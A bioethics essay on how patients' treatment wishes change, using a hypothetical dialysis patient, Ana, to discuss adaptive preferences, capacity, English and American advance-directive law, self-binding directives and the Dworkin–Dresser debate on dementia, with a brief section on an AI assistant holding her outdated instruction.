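Other critics think researchers accept reports of happiness too readily. *In the Literature* (2006), an essay in the AMA's ethics journal by someone who writes as both a parent and a patient, discusses teenagers who were born at extremely low weight and rated their quality of life highly. The writer wants facts about conditions and treatments rather than scores "that may be drenched in lemonade", and quotes a social worker's warning against confusing coping with quality of life. The Australian study also cites earlier research in which some people's well-being fell after they became disabled and stayed low, with steeper falls among those who were younger or older than middle age at the time.

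Neither criticism removes the gap between outsiders' estimates and patients' reports. But the critics show that an average is little help in predicting how a particular patient will adapt. If a doctor tells Ana that most people get used to dialysis, that is probably true, but she might not.

### When people settle for less

Even if Ana has adapted, some philosophers would hesitate to take her new wish at face value. Jon Elster explained why in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they were sour anyway. In Elster's sense, a person forms an adaptive preference when they stop wanting something because it is out of reach and wanting it is painful, without noticing that this is why. Elster thought that such preferences lack autonomy because the limits on people's options shape them without people's awareness.

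He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, and from learning by experience. One way to tell the difference is to see whether the preference reverses when the option returns. If the fox eats the grapes once someone lowers the branch, he hadn't rejected them because of anything he learned about them.

Patients' accounts sometimes sound a little like the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The wife of one ALS patient told Pols and Limburg that she had started to hate cycling as it became harder, until she no longer minded being unable to do it. She used this to explain why her husband had lost interest in food.

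Martha Nussbaum's version of the worry is about justice. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes poor women in rural India who were undernourished and had no reliable clean water, but did not see this as a wrong until a government programme encouraged them to think about it. Their lack of complaint did not prove that they had what they were owed. Jølstad attributes a similar argument to Amartya Sen, who objected to sharing out resources by how satisfied people feel, since a rich man may be miserable for lack of champagne. Similarly, a patient who no longer minds being stuck indoors may still be entitled to a ramp and a carer.

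Elizabeth Barnes objects to applying this argument to disability. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that a physical disability is in itself a difference, like being left-handed or gay, and need not make a person's life worse overall. She says people who dismiss disabled people's contentment as adaptive have usually assumed that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute. The same reasoning could discredit almost any minority's account of its own life. Polly Mitchell, whom Jølstad also cites, likewise argues that adapting to illness mostly isn't a case of adaptive preference, and warns against dismissing patients' testimony.

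Barnes's reply is persuasive against anyone whose only evidence of a distorted preference is that the person has a disability. It is less useful for an illness that causes constant pain or gets worse every month. But Ana doesn't need it, because she can believe that kidney failure is simply bad for her, and eagerly accept a transplant if offered one, while still thinking that life on dialysis is worth having. She is choosing between dialysis and death, and both are open to her, whereas the fox disparaged something he couldn't have. Ana would be making his mistake if she decided that healthy kidneys were overrated, but even that wouldn't make her wrong to prefer dialysis to dying.

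Jølstad also argues that adaptation should be taken seriously because it reduces suffering. If two people are equally poor but one is happy and the other miserable, the miserable one is worse off, even if the happy one became happy by lowering her expectations. Still, some kinds of adaptation are worse than others. Jølstad cites a list by Menzel and colleagues that includes learning new skills and changing one's goals, but also denying that anything is wrong. Denial matters for treatment decisions even if it makes a patient feel better. If Ana wanted to continue dialysis because she believed it was curing her kidneys, she would misunderstand her situation, and her doctor would have to question whether she had the capacity to decide.

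### Experiences that nobody can judge beforehand

L. A. Paul argues that some choices cannot be made in the usual way. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she asks readers to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says it is wonderful, but they say this after becoming vampires. An experience can be transformative because it teaches you something you could not have known without having it, or because it changes what you care about. Becoming a vampire would do both, and Paul thinks having a child can too.

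The usual method is to give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by the chance of that outcome, and pick the option with the highest total. If you can't know what an outcome would be like for you, you have no value to give it. If the experience will change your values, you have two possible values for the outcome, one from before the change and one from after, and no obvious way to choose between them. Suppose Ana would rather die than live a life she rated below 0.5. She should refuse dialysis if she uses the healthy people's rating of 0.39, but accept it if she uses the patients' rating of 0.56. She is in the first group when she chooses, and will be in the second if she accepts dialysis.

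The natural objection is that Ana can learn from other patients, without having experienced dialysis herself, that most people who try it are glad they did. Paul answers that such evidence describes other people, and that someone who decided purely on the statistics would leave her own view of her future out of a very personal decision. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. That seems a reasonable way to think about having children, but someone frightened of dying may care much more about whether other patients are in pain.

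Patients can also try a treatment before committing to it, provided they can stop. Some of the patients Spoden and colleagues interviewed wanted to decide step by step, and were even open to trying invasive ventilation and stopping if they or their families could not adapt. This would solve part of Paul's problem, since they would be judging a life they had lived, but by then the ventilator might have changed what they cared about. The Polish patients did not have this option because they could not stop treatment.

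Paul's argument weakens Ana's original refusal more than her present wish, because she had never had dialysis when she refused it. But her present wish isn't necessarily right, since she can know from experience what dialysis is like without knowing whether her priorities have changed for the better.

### Five causes of the same wish

A wish to continue or stop dialysis can have several causes. Khaleghparast and colleagues mention one study that followed heart failure patients over time and attributed changes in their preferences to symptoms, emotional state and family influence. For Ana, it helps to separate five causes.

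| Cause | Why Ana might want to continue | Why she might want to stop | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | She learns that she can travel between sessions | She learns that she can't have a transplant | Asking what she knew when she gave her earlier answer |
| Adjustment | Sessions have become routine and she has found new things to enjoy | She has done what she stayed alive to do and feels ready to go | Seeing whether the wish lasts and fits her other goals |
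| Passing mood | She is elated after a good week | She is in despair after a bad one | Asking again in a few days, and treating pain or depression |
| Deprivation | Nobody has offered her good end-of-life care at home, so stopping frightens her | She has no transport or help at home, so every session is an ordeal | Offering what is missing and asking again |
| Pressure | Her son begs her not to give up | Her son hints that she is a burden | Talking to her alone |

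In every row, she might say the same thing, whether "I want to carry on" or "I want to stop now." A transcript of her conversation with the AI assistant would not show which row described her unless somebody had asked her further questions.

Several causes can also act at once. Mr Jansen, another of Pols and Limburg's patients, at first told his family he did not want a feeding tube. Two days later he choked so badly that they thought he was dying. His wife asked him, in front of their sons, whether he wanted to choke, and he replied that she had convinced him. He had learned something about his illness, he had just been terrified, and his family was pressing him. Pols and Limburg describe such changes as rational responses to a changed situation, because the tube now solves a real problem for the patient. His wife said he even came to look forward to it, so passing panic is less likely to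 be the whole explanation. His values may not have changed, since he could have cared about eating in peace all along.

Earlier wishes need the same scrutiny. Most of the German patients who rejected life-sustaining treatment from the outset did so without first hearing about their options from a doctor. One man dreaded ending up immobile and attached to machines, and asked his doctor for a pill that would end his life quickly. The doctor replied that euthanasia was illegal in Germany, but did not mention that patients there can have life-sustaining treatment withdrawn. Someone who refuses a ventilator because he thinks he could never have it withdrawn has misunderstood what the hospital would offer him.

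How much to trust a new wish depends on its cause. If Ana has learned something important, the new wish should count for more than the old one. The same is usually true if she has adjusted to dialysis, because she is the one living on it and healthy people tend to expect it to be worse than it is. If she is in a passing low mood, her clinicians should treat whatever is causing it and wait before doing anything irreversible. If she wants to stop because she can't get to the clinic, someone should arrange transport before treating her wish as a settled view of dialysis. If her son is pressuring her, her agreement is not fully voluntary, and someone should speak to her without him. None of these doubts would justify automatically going back to her original refusal, because fear or a relative's bad experience could have produced that too.

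Ana has wanted to continue for three months, so her wish is probably not a passing mood. Adjustment and deprivation are harder to tell apart, because both can last for years and both feel to the patient like her own opinion. Elster's test helps distinguish them. If Ana is content with exhausting trips to the clinic but changes her mind as soon as someone offers her dialysis at home, she had been putting up with the trips for lack of anything better, though she would still have wanted to live.

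## Consent while the patient can still decide

After three months on dialysis, Ana has capacity and wants to continue, although she once said she never would. Her doctors should continue the treatment, because a capable patient's present decision overrides her earlier ones. Whatever changed her mind may give them reason to talk to her, offer help or check that nobody is pressuring her, but it doesn't entitle them to overrule her.

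### Why the latest decision counts

An advance directive stands in for a decision the patient can no longer make, so it has no role while she can still decide. If signing one meant giving up the right to change her mind, doctors could hold her to a refusal of treatment she signed years earlier, even if she was now awake, well informed and asking to be treated.

While a patient can still decide, doctors should follow her current decision, even if she made an earlier one more carefully. Ana may have refused after weeks of thought and changed her mind after a single frightening night. But if the more careful decision counted, somebody would have to compare the two, and it would usually be the doctor, who could then pick whichever he agreed with. The drawback of following the current decision is that capable patients will sometimes act on a worse decision than one they made before.

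Consent is a continuing process for the same reason. Ana has three sessions a week, or about 156 a year, and the form she signed once she was well enough doesn't establish that she consents to each one. In practice she consents by turning up and holding out her arm. Staff need to repeat the whole discussion only if her health, the treatment or the alternatives have changed. She can also withdraw consent during a session, and if she does, the nurses should disconnect her as soon as they safely can.

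### Testing capacity

All this assumes that Ana has capacity, which doctors usually judge by four abilities. Suppose she asks to stop dialysis. She shows understanding if she can explain in her own words that the machine does the work of her kidneys and that she would probably die within weeks without it. She lacks appreciation if she can recite those facts but insists that her own kidneys have recovered. She shows reasoning if she can connect the facts to what she cares about, for example by comparing the exhaustion after each session with the extra time dialysis gives her. She must also be able to express a choice, whether by speech, writing or, if necessary, blinking.

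In *Advance Decisions*, the barrister Alex Ruck Keene (2026) points out that people may refuse treatment for reasons that have nothing to do with the treatment or that doctors consider deeply unwise. He also warns of the "protection imperative", the pull professionals feel towards setting the bar for capacity too high when a decision alarms them.

None of the four abilities requires a patient to agree with her earlier decisions. A patient who has all of them will change her mind when the facts change, when she finds out what a treatment is like, or when she comes to care about something else. Sometimes a refusal to reconsider is more worrying, as when a patient keeps repeating "no machines" without taking in that she would need one for only two days.

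Consistency matters over short periods. In Ozeki-Hayashi and Wilkinson's *‘An Unimaginable Challenge’* (2025), a British neurologist describes checking that patients remember their decision and that it is consistent. A patient who asks at ten o'clock to stop treatment and at quarter past to continue it, with no memory of the first request, may be unable to hold the information for long enough to use it. A change of mind between March and June doesn't suggest this problem. A reversal can be a reason to assess capacity, but the doctor must find that the patient lacks a required ability before concluding that she lacks capacity.

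### The English and American rules

In England and Wales, sections 24 to 26 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* govern advance decisions to refuse treatment. American states make their own laws, and the Uniform Law Commission drafts models for them to adopt. Its current model for advance directives is the *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023).

| Question | Mental Capacity Act | Uniform Act |
|---|---|---|
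| What can a person decide in advance? | To refuse a specified treatment; everyday language will do (s. 24(1)–(2)) | Any goals, preferences or wishes about receiving or refusing care (s. 2(13)) |
| What form must a refusal of life-sustaining treatment take? | Written, signed and witnessed, with a statement that it applies even if life is at risk (s. 25(5)–(6)) | No set form; speech is enough (s. 7, comment) |
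| Does it apply while the person has capacity? | No (s. 25(3)) | The person keeps the right to decide (s. 3(b)) |
| How can the person take it back? | At any time while capable, and not necessarily in writing (s. 24(3)–(4)) | By any act that clearly shows the intention, including telling a health-care professional (s. 15(b)) |
| What if the person later contradicts it? | It is invalid if they have done anything "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining their fixed decision (s. 25(2)(c)) | A later instruction revokes an earlier one as far as they conflict (s. 7(c)) |

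The English rule on inconsistent conduct covers people who never formally withdrew a decision but plainly no longer held to it. Ruck Keene gives the example of a woman in a case from before the Act, who had refused treatment in advance because of a belief she gave up when she converted to Islam. In *Re PW* (2021), the judge held that words can count as well as deeds, even if the person says them after losing capacity. He added that courts should not strain to find an inconsistency, but that fluctuating support for a decision may well show that it is no longer fixed. In an earlier case, *Re QQ*, another judge thought that fleeting remarks in favour of treatment would not be enough. It is hard to say in advance whether a court will treat a person's remarks as fleeting or as a sign of fluctuating support.

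In England, Ana's original remark could not have barred the emergency dialysis because she never put it in writing before a witness, but doctors would still have had to consider it as evidence of her wishes. Under the Uniform Act, it would probably have counted as an instruction, and the doctors would have had to work out whether "long-term" covered an emergency.

By moment (b) this difference has disappeared, because Ana is capable and her saying she wants to continue is enough in both systems. She doesn't have to prove that she has recovered. If a doctor recorded during the emergency that she lacked capacity because an infection had made her delirious, that finding lapses under section 4(d) of the Uniform Act when the delirium clears. Doctors who still doubted her capacity would need a new examination.

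Neither system discounts a preference because illness helped to form it. In *Re AK* (2001), which Ruck Keene discusses, a man with motor neurone disease asked doctors to switch off his ventilator once he had been unable to communicate for two weeks. The judge gave his wishes weight partly because he had formed them "in the fullest possible knowledge of impending reality". Unlike AK, Ana wants to continue treatment, but her three months on dialysis support her decision in the same way.

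### A request to stop in a bad week

Moment (c) is harder, because acting on Ana's request would probably kill her. Her doctor can start by finding out whether she is refusing today's session or ending treatment altogether. If she has capacity, nobody may dialyse her today against her will. But a patient who misses one session usually has days before she is in serious danger, so her doctor can keep her later sessions booked and talk to her again tomorrow.

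What else the doctor does depends on what is wrong:

- **Pain.** Pain may leave her capacity intact while making the next hour seem unbearable. The doctor should relieve it quickly and then ask again. If she still wants to stop, her request stands.
- **Delirium.** This is sudden confusion, often from an infection or a drug, and a delirious patient may not know where she is or what the machine does. Doctors treat the cause, give treatment that can't wait on the usual authority for patients who lack capacity, and ask her when her mind clears.
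- **Depression.** A depressed patient may be able to recite every relevant fact. The doctor has to find out whether depression stops her from weighing them, for instance because she is certain that nothing can help even though a change of medication helped last month.

A wish to die does not by itself determine whether a person has the capacity to decide. Ruck Keene argues that suicidal thoughts are relevant to capacity only if they come from an impairment of the mind that leaves the person unable to decide.

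Treating depression also doesn't always address the reason for such a wish. In *Beyond the surface*, Thurn, Chiò and colleagues (2026) asked 121 ALS patients about a general desire for death to come sooner and about whether they could imagine ending their own lives. Fifteen patients scored high on the first measure and 34 on the second, but only 11 on both. Patients with a general desire for death had more depressive symptoms, but the strongest predictors of that desire were loneliness and a reduced sense of meaning. Thoughts of ending one's life had no significant link with depression or anxiety scores. The groups were small, and because the researchers asked each patient only once, the study can't show how long such wishes last. It does suggest that Ana's doctor should ask about loneliness as well as symptoms of depression.

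The doctors cannot wait indefinitely to act on Ana's request. *Forensic-psychiatric and medico-legal challenges in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, a review of assisted dying for people with mental disorders, recommends repeated assessment where capacity fluctuates. Refusing dialysis is legally different from asking for help to die, but asking more than once makes sense here too. If Ana repeats her request over several days, with her pain under control, her capacity intact and nobody pressuring her, the doctors should stop dialysis and care for her as she dies.

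When a patient's capacity is in doubt, the Uniform Act favors keeping her alive. She can object to a finding that she lacks capacity, and a second professional can normally confirm the finding. But if she is asking for life-sustaining treatment, section 5(e) requires a court, not just two professionals' findings, before that treatment can be withdrawn.

### Trials of treatment, and doctors who cannot stop

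A patient who can't tell whether she could live with a treatment may prefer to try it for a fixed period. In a time-limited trial, she and her doctors agree how long it will last, what would count as success and when they will review it. If it fails, they stop and turn to comfort care. Ana might have agreed to try dialysis for three months and to count it a success if she could get home after each session and still cook for her family. The trial has to be long enough for the first miserable weeks to pass, though she can withdraw consent at any time. The main use of the agreement is to ensure that somebody asks her in month three whether she wants to continue, so that treatment doesn't carry on merely because it has started.

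None of this works if treatment cannot be stopped, and doctors in different countries disagree about whether it can be. Ozeki-Hayashi and Wilkinson interviewed 16 doctors in Japan, Britain and the United States about an imaginary 29-year-old man with ALS. In one version, he had chosen invasive ventilation and later asked to stop. In another, he collapsed and woke on a ventilator he had not agreed to.

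The British and American doctors thought the ventilated ALS patient had a right to refuse treatment, and one British doctor said continuing it would be an assault. The Japanese doctors said the decision was not the patient's alone, and some believed withdrawing the ventilator would be illegal. Japanese law is unclear. Prosecutors have pursued doctors in two cases. One ended in a suspended prison sentence and the other in dropped charges, but the patients had not clearly consented to stopping treatment in either case. A Japanese guideline allows withdrawal at the end of life, but doctors disagree about whether ventilated ALS patients have reached that stage. One British doctor said such patients had six months to live, while a Japanese doctor said they could live for more than ten years.

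Some Japanese doctors therefore refuse to start ventilation unless the patient accepts that it can never be stopped. This is honest, but it forces the patient to make a permanent decision before trying the treatment. British patients could stop if they wished, but ventilation for ALS is so scarce that most of the British doctors don't mention it unless the patient does. Between 27% and 45% of ALS patients in Japan have invasive ventilation, while in Britain it is rare. Ozeki-Hayashi and Wilkinson suggest time-limited trials as one answer, though they don't know whether Japanese patients and families would accept them. The study covers only sixteen doctors discussing imaginary cases, so it can't show how common these views are, but it does show that a patient's right to change her mind depends partly on what her doctors believe they are allowed to do.

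### Self-binding directives

English judges have indicated that an advance decision cannot order others to ignore later behaviour that contradicts it. Some people with bipolar disorder or psychosis want to give that order. A self-binding directive is an instruction to override the wishes one expects to express during a future episode of illness. For example, a man who has twice emptied his savings while manic might write, when well, that if he stops sleeping and starts borrowing money, his doctors should admit him to hospital even if he objects. Such a directive is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release.

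Self-binding directives are attractive mainly because they let doctors act early. Compulsory treatment usually requires a serious risk of harm, and by then the patient may already have lost their money or their marriage. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, an interview study of the Dutch system by van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), one patient explained that the hospital could not step in without a directive because the patient never became dangerous enough.

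Few places give such directives legal force. Another study with the same main title, by Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compares three European systems:

- **The Netherlands** has had a specific law since 2008. A capable person aged 16 or over writes the directive with a mental health professional, and an independent doctor confirms capacity. It has to state the triggers, the treatment and the maximum duration. A judge must authorise any compulsory treatment under it, which can take more than four weeks.
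- **Germany** makes advance refusals binding even in psychiatry, but nobody can order their own compulsory treatment on conditions they have set themselves.
- **England and Wales** have no specific law. A person can ask in advance for an assessment under the Mental Health Act when certain symptoms appear, but the assessors still have to agree that admission is necessary.

The Dutch law also makes a directive hard to undo. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025), revoking one requires the same steps as making it, including the capacity assessment.

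In the United States, section 9(d) of the Uniform Act gives states an optional clause that lets people give up the right to revoke a mental health directive during a psychiatric event they specify. This waiver must be in a separate document, with two adult witnesses physically present. The Utah Legislature's *75A-9-114 Revocation*, in force since 1 January 2026, follows the Act's general rule on revocation but omits this exception.

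It is unclear how far these directives depart from the rule that a capable patient's latest decision takes precedence. Under the Uniform Law Commission's commentary, doctors carry out the directive once someone finds that the patient lacks capacity, and Scholten and colleagues consider it impermissible to override a capable patient's refusal. On that view, the directive only determines which of an incapable patient's wishes count. But the promised benefit comes from acting at the first warning signs, when the patient may still have capacity. Doctors can prevent more harm by stepping in earlier, but it is then harder to show that the patient lacks capacity.

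In a UK survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder, 82% favoured self-binding directives (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*). Most of those in favour wrote that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Of the 12% who were against, two in five said their thinking when unwell was still valid. The survey probably overstates support, because under 6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed it, and the question began with the claim that "some people think" such a directive is a good idea.

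There is less evidence about what happens when people use these directives. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed 13 professionals and seven patients who had a directive. They reported that patients had more control, got help earlier and had better relationships with professionals. The professionals had passed on the invitations to patients, so patients with bad experiences may be missing. Few Dutch patients have a directive, and doctors rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one. Scholten and colleagues say that psychiatric advance directives in general reduce involuntary admissions, but that doesn't show what the self-binding clause adds.

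Critics object that relatives or doctors may push someone into signing a directive, that staff may activate it too soon, and that consent given years ago may no longer be valid. Witnesses and regular reviews can reduce these risks. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further and calls for an end to all involuntary treatment. A deeper objection is that the person refusing treatment today may have changed his mind. The best reply comes from people who have been through several episodes and, after each recovery, wished that someone had stepped in sooner. They have experienced both states of mind and have repeatedly endorsed the judgment they make when well.

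Ana has no such record. If she asked her doctors now to ignore any future request to stop dialysis, she would be guessing how she would feel. If they honoured a request to stop, she would die and could not tell them whether they had been right. The Uniform Act also limits the clause to mental health care.

### An AI agent with a standing instruction

Suppose Ana's assistant still has her old instruction to decline long-term dialysis. While she has capacity, that instruction has authority only as a record of what she currently wants. Once she clearly says otherwise, the assistant has to stop acting on it. She shouldn't have to find a settings page or use the word "revoke", since the law doesn't require such formalities when she tells a doctor she has changed her mind.

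An unclear message needs more care. A patient who writes "I can't face this any more" may be refusing treatment or describing a bad day. If the assistant cancels her sessions, it may be treating a complaint as a decision to die. If it does nothing and she meant to refuse, the people who must respect her refusal may never learn of it. The assistant should ask her what she means and help her reach a clinician that day.

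The assistant also can't go back to Ana's older instruction on the grounds that she is too upset for her current decision to count. The Uniform Act presumes that she has capacity, and outside the courts only a suitable professional who has examined her can find that she lacks it. The assistant can't be her legal agent either, because section 2 limits that role to human beings.

Under section 17(e) of the Uniform Act, a human agent who learns that a patient has revoked a directive must tell the responsible clinician as soon as reasonably feasible. The Act puts no such duty on software. Yet a patient can revoke an instruction by any act that clearly shows she intends to, and section 16(c) prevents anyone from rejecting a revocation solely because it is electronic. Ana might therefore validly revoke her refusal in a chat with an AI system while the hospital, unaware of the change, keeps relying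 on the old version.

An expiry date meant to guard against outdated instructions can also defeat the patient's wishes. Ruck Keene describes a man with motor neurone disease, known as XB, who used a form from the internet to refuse, in advance, life-sustaining treatment once he could no longer communicate. The form had a "valid until" box, and a professional filled in a date without asking him. By the time his case reached court, he could no longer communicate a new decision, and the date was days away. The judge ruled that the date did not bind XB because he had never agreed to it. If Ana's assistant automatically deleted her instructions after a year, she could be left without any when she can no longer give new ones. The assistant would do better to ask her again while she can still answer.

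## When earlier instructions conflict with present wishes after capacity is lost

A capable patient can settle a conflict between her old instructions and her new wishes by saying which she means. Once she has lost capacity, somebody else has to settle it. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how to do this, and many of them discuss Margo, a woman who had Alzheimer's disease.

Andrew Firlik was a medical student when he met Margo, who had dementia. According to *Taking Care* (2005), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, she was always pleased to see him but never knew his name. Her place in her book jumped around from day to day, and she listened to the same song and painted the same pastel shapes over and over. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people I have ever known". In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo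 had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure, her doctors would have to decide whether to follow the directive or treat her.

Margo's directive and pneumonia are fictional. Her contentment was real but not typical, since many people with Alzheimer's are often frightened or anxious, as Hawkins (2014) points out in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*. Conflicts this stark are also fairly rare. Vogelstein estimates in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* that only a small proportion of patients without capacity have lost the desires behind their directives. Patients can keep those desires while lacking capacity, as when a man under anaesthetic still doesn't want the transfusion he refused the day before.

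### Why Dworkin would let Margo die

Dworkin has one argument from Margo's autonomy and another from her own good. For the first, Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks why we should ever respect a choice that seems bad for the person making it. A common answer is that people usually know their own interests best. But we also let people smoke who think they shouldn't, and we let a patient give up treatment so that somebody else can have it. Dworkin concludes that autonomy is valuable because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. The argument about Margo then runs:

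1. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their whole lives by their own values.
2. Margo can no longer do this, so her present wishes lack the authority of a capable person's.
3. Her care in dementia is part of the life she was shaping when she signed the directive.
4. She did not change her mind while she was capable.
5. Respect for her autonomy therefore requires her doctors to withhold the antibiotics.

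This is the standard defence of precedent autonomy, and most of the dispute is about the claim that Margo's present wishes have lost their authority. Dworkin supports that claim with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions. An accident leaves him deranged, and he begs for one. Dworkin thinks we should withhold it if we are sure that he would recover and be appalled to have received it. But if he begged with a clear mind, because he found that he wanted to live, we should give it to him, even if we were just as sure that he would be appalled the next day. Since he would regret the transfusion in both versions, the difference must be that only the clear-headed man can cancel his earlier refusal.

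Vogelstein replies, convincingly, that the deranged man still has his faith. His confusion hides it, much as sleep would, which is why it comes back when he recovers. Margo's old values are not coming back, so the man's case doesn't show that a value keeps its authority after a person has permanently lost it.

Dworkin accepted that the argument has "austere consequences". If a patient with severe dementia pleads for treatment that she once refused, we may find it inhumane to withhold it, but on this view giving it violates her autonomy.

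The argument from Margo's own good depends on distinguishing two kinds of interest. People have experiential interests in things they enjoy, such as music or a good meal, and critical interests in whatever they think makes their lives good, such as raising their children well. Dworkin holds that critical interests matter more, that people keep them after forgetting them, and that Margo can't form new ones. If he is right, her directive is the best guide to what is good for her, and it would be better for her to die. He compares the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which can affect the whole work.

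Hawkins objects that this makes a person's good alien to her. In Hawkins's example, Rupina is much like Margo but has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. Hawkins proposes that something can be good in itself for a person at a given time only if she responds to it positively, or would if she knew about it. A child who hates broccoli may still benefit from eating it, but only because it keeps her healthy enough to enjoy turning cartwheels. Rupina's death could not benefit her in this way, because it would not lead to anything she could later enjoy.

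A defender of Dworkin could answer that the benefit is to her life as a whole and not to any moment in it, but then it is hard to see why letting her die would be a kindness to her.

Hawkins's objection is strong, but it applies only to the argument based on Margo's own good. Hawkins leaves open whether respect for autonomy should decide the matter.

### Can a value she has lost still be hers?

Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that a surrogate's decision can affect only the patient's present and future. On this view, Margo no longer has the interests behind her directive, so the surrogate should serve the interests she has now, and she should get the antibiotics. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues more cautiously that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She also thinks that following directives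 strictly would deny Margo the freedom capable people have to drop a decision that no longer suits them.

Dworkin answers that some past interests can still be satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a sailor who cared about preserving his wooden boat. After he dies, his friends can still look after it for his sake. This shows that Margo's old wish might still matter. But following the directive would deprive Margo of a life she enjoys, whereas looking after the boat does the sailor no harm.

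Vogelstein argues that lost desires have no claim under autonomy at all, using the case of Jim, who reveres the colour blue and orders a blue car. Before the dealer paints it, an illness destroys his colour vision and every memory and concept of colour. The dealer rings Jim's wife to ask whether he still wants blue. The argument is:

1. Jim's wife would not violate his autonomy by choosing another colour, because he no longer has any desire about it.
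2. A patient like Margo has likewise lost the desires behind her directive.
3. No difference between the two cases matters to autonomy.
4. So giving her antibiotics does not violate her autonomy, and her well-being can decide.

The philosopher John K. Davis suggested that old desires seem irrelevant only because new ones have usually replaced them. The case also counts against this suggestion, because Jim has no new desire about colour.

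But Jim never said that he wanted a blue car even if he stopped caring about blue. Most wishes carry an unspoken condition like this. Someone who orders tomorrow's lunch assumes she will still want it. Margo's imagined directive, however, was written for the time when she would have stopped caring. Vogelstein replies that what a desire is about can't determine whether it counts, and that people are biased in favor of directives because they want others to follow their own. Neither reply is decisive. Someone who plans for the loss of a desire has made a decision about that loss, which Jim had not. And people could also be biased against following the directive, since few like the idea of letting a cheerful woman die of pneumonia.

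It may also matter how Margo lost the value. Hawkins describes Fariya, who longs to publish her poems and later becomes a critic who is glad she never did. Publishing them now would not benefit her. Dworkin could agree, because Fariya rejected her old ambition, whereas Margo only forgot hers. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether a forgotten value should remain in force.

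### What gives a present wish authority?

Dworkin thinks a wish has authority only if the person can still direct her life by her values. Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, responds that this takes two abilities, holding values and acting on them, and that Alzheimer's can destroy the second while leaving the first. A woman may still believe that she ought to help other people but be too confused to work out how. Jaworska argues that holding values matters most for autonomy and is enough to give a person critical interests. A surrogate can help the patient act on her values, so her present values should take priority over conflicting earlier ones.

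Valuing something is more than enjoying it. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives: The Principle of Determining Authenticity*, sets out Jaworska's three marks of valuing something: the person thinks she is right to care about it, her self-worth is tied to it, and it matters to her whether or not she experiences it. A grandmother who wants her grandson to be happy, even if she will never hear how he is doing, values his happiness.

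Firlik doesn't say whether Margo valued her painting in this way or merely liked it. If she merely liked it, Jaworska's 1999 argument does not clearly support giving her the antibiotics. But Jaworska goes further in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Even if a patient no longer counts as a person, her interest in surviving can outweigh her earlier interest in the shape of her life, because a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to a life that went well. On that view, Margo should get the antibiotics whether she valued painting or merely liked it.

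A follower of Dworkin might reply that values produced by a brain disease are not genuine, just as nobody would hold a man to convictions he announced while taking a hallucinogen. Carter answers that the drug wears off and the man would then disown what he said, but Margo's dementia is permanent. For Carter, the surrogate should therefore ask whether Margo, with her dementia, would disown her present contentment if she could reflect on it. Carter thinks she would not. Carter grants that if Margo could reflect, she might start worrying about her dignity again, but sees no reason to act on a worry she doesn't have now. That is a sensible practical rule, though it assumes much of what Dworkin denies.

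In a 2004 essay on Dworkin, Seana Shiffrin argues that autonomy matters partly because it lets people control their own experience through their own choices. On this view, Margo's choices deserve protection even if they express no deeper values, because she can still choose and have preferences. If she wants to go on living, or simply accepts the tablets, her doctors should treat her. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly argues that patients with dementia keep some right to make present choices because doing so gives them a sense of liberty.

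Deferring to a patient's present choice is harder to defend when that choice defeats something she plainly needs. Suppose Margo pushes the needle away because it hurts, with no idea that she might die without the injection. If her will has full authority, her doctors must let her die to spare her a pinprick. Shiffrin's argument gives them a good reason to offer tablets, wait an hour or ask a nurse she likes to try again, but it is less convincing as a reason to treat the refusal as final.

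In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, Walsh (2020) applies the idea of transformative experience to dementia and argues that the resulting changes in preference are legitimate and should carry moral weight. Walsh adds that clinicians already tend to favour what patients want after the onset of dementia. Margo knows what her life with dementia is like, which her earlier self did not. But she can no longer compare that life with what she used to care about, so neither she nor her earlier self knows everything relevant.

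### Is she still the same person?

All of this assumes that the woman who signed the directive and the woman with pneumonia are the same person. Dresser raised the possibility that they are not. On one influential theory, a person survives only as long as enough of her memories, beliefs and character carry over from one time to the next. If severe dementia prevents this, the old Margo no longer exists and a new person has taken her place. One person can't refuse antibiotics on behalf of another, so the doctors should treat the new one. Dworkin believes that identity survives dementia, but he admits that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it did not.

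The best objection is that a human being can lose the abilities that make someone a person without ceasing to exist. David DeGrazia made this point in 1999, suggesting that we may, for example, be essentially conscious minds who are persons for only part of our lives. The President's Council on Bioethics argues more plainly that Margo survives because she has the same living body. People who held her hand years ago and hold it now are sure that it is hers. The Council still refuses to let one choice, made perhaps twenty years ago, govern everything afterwards, and it thinks Margo's happiness makes a compelling case for overriding the directive.

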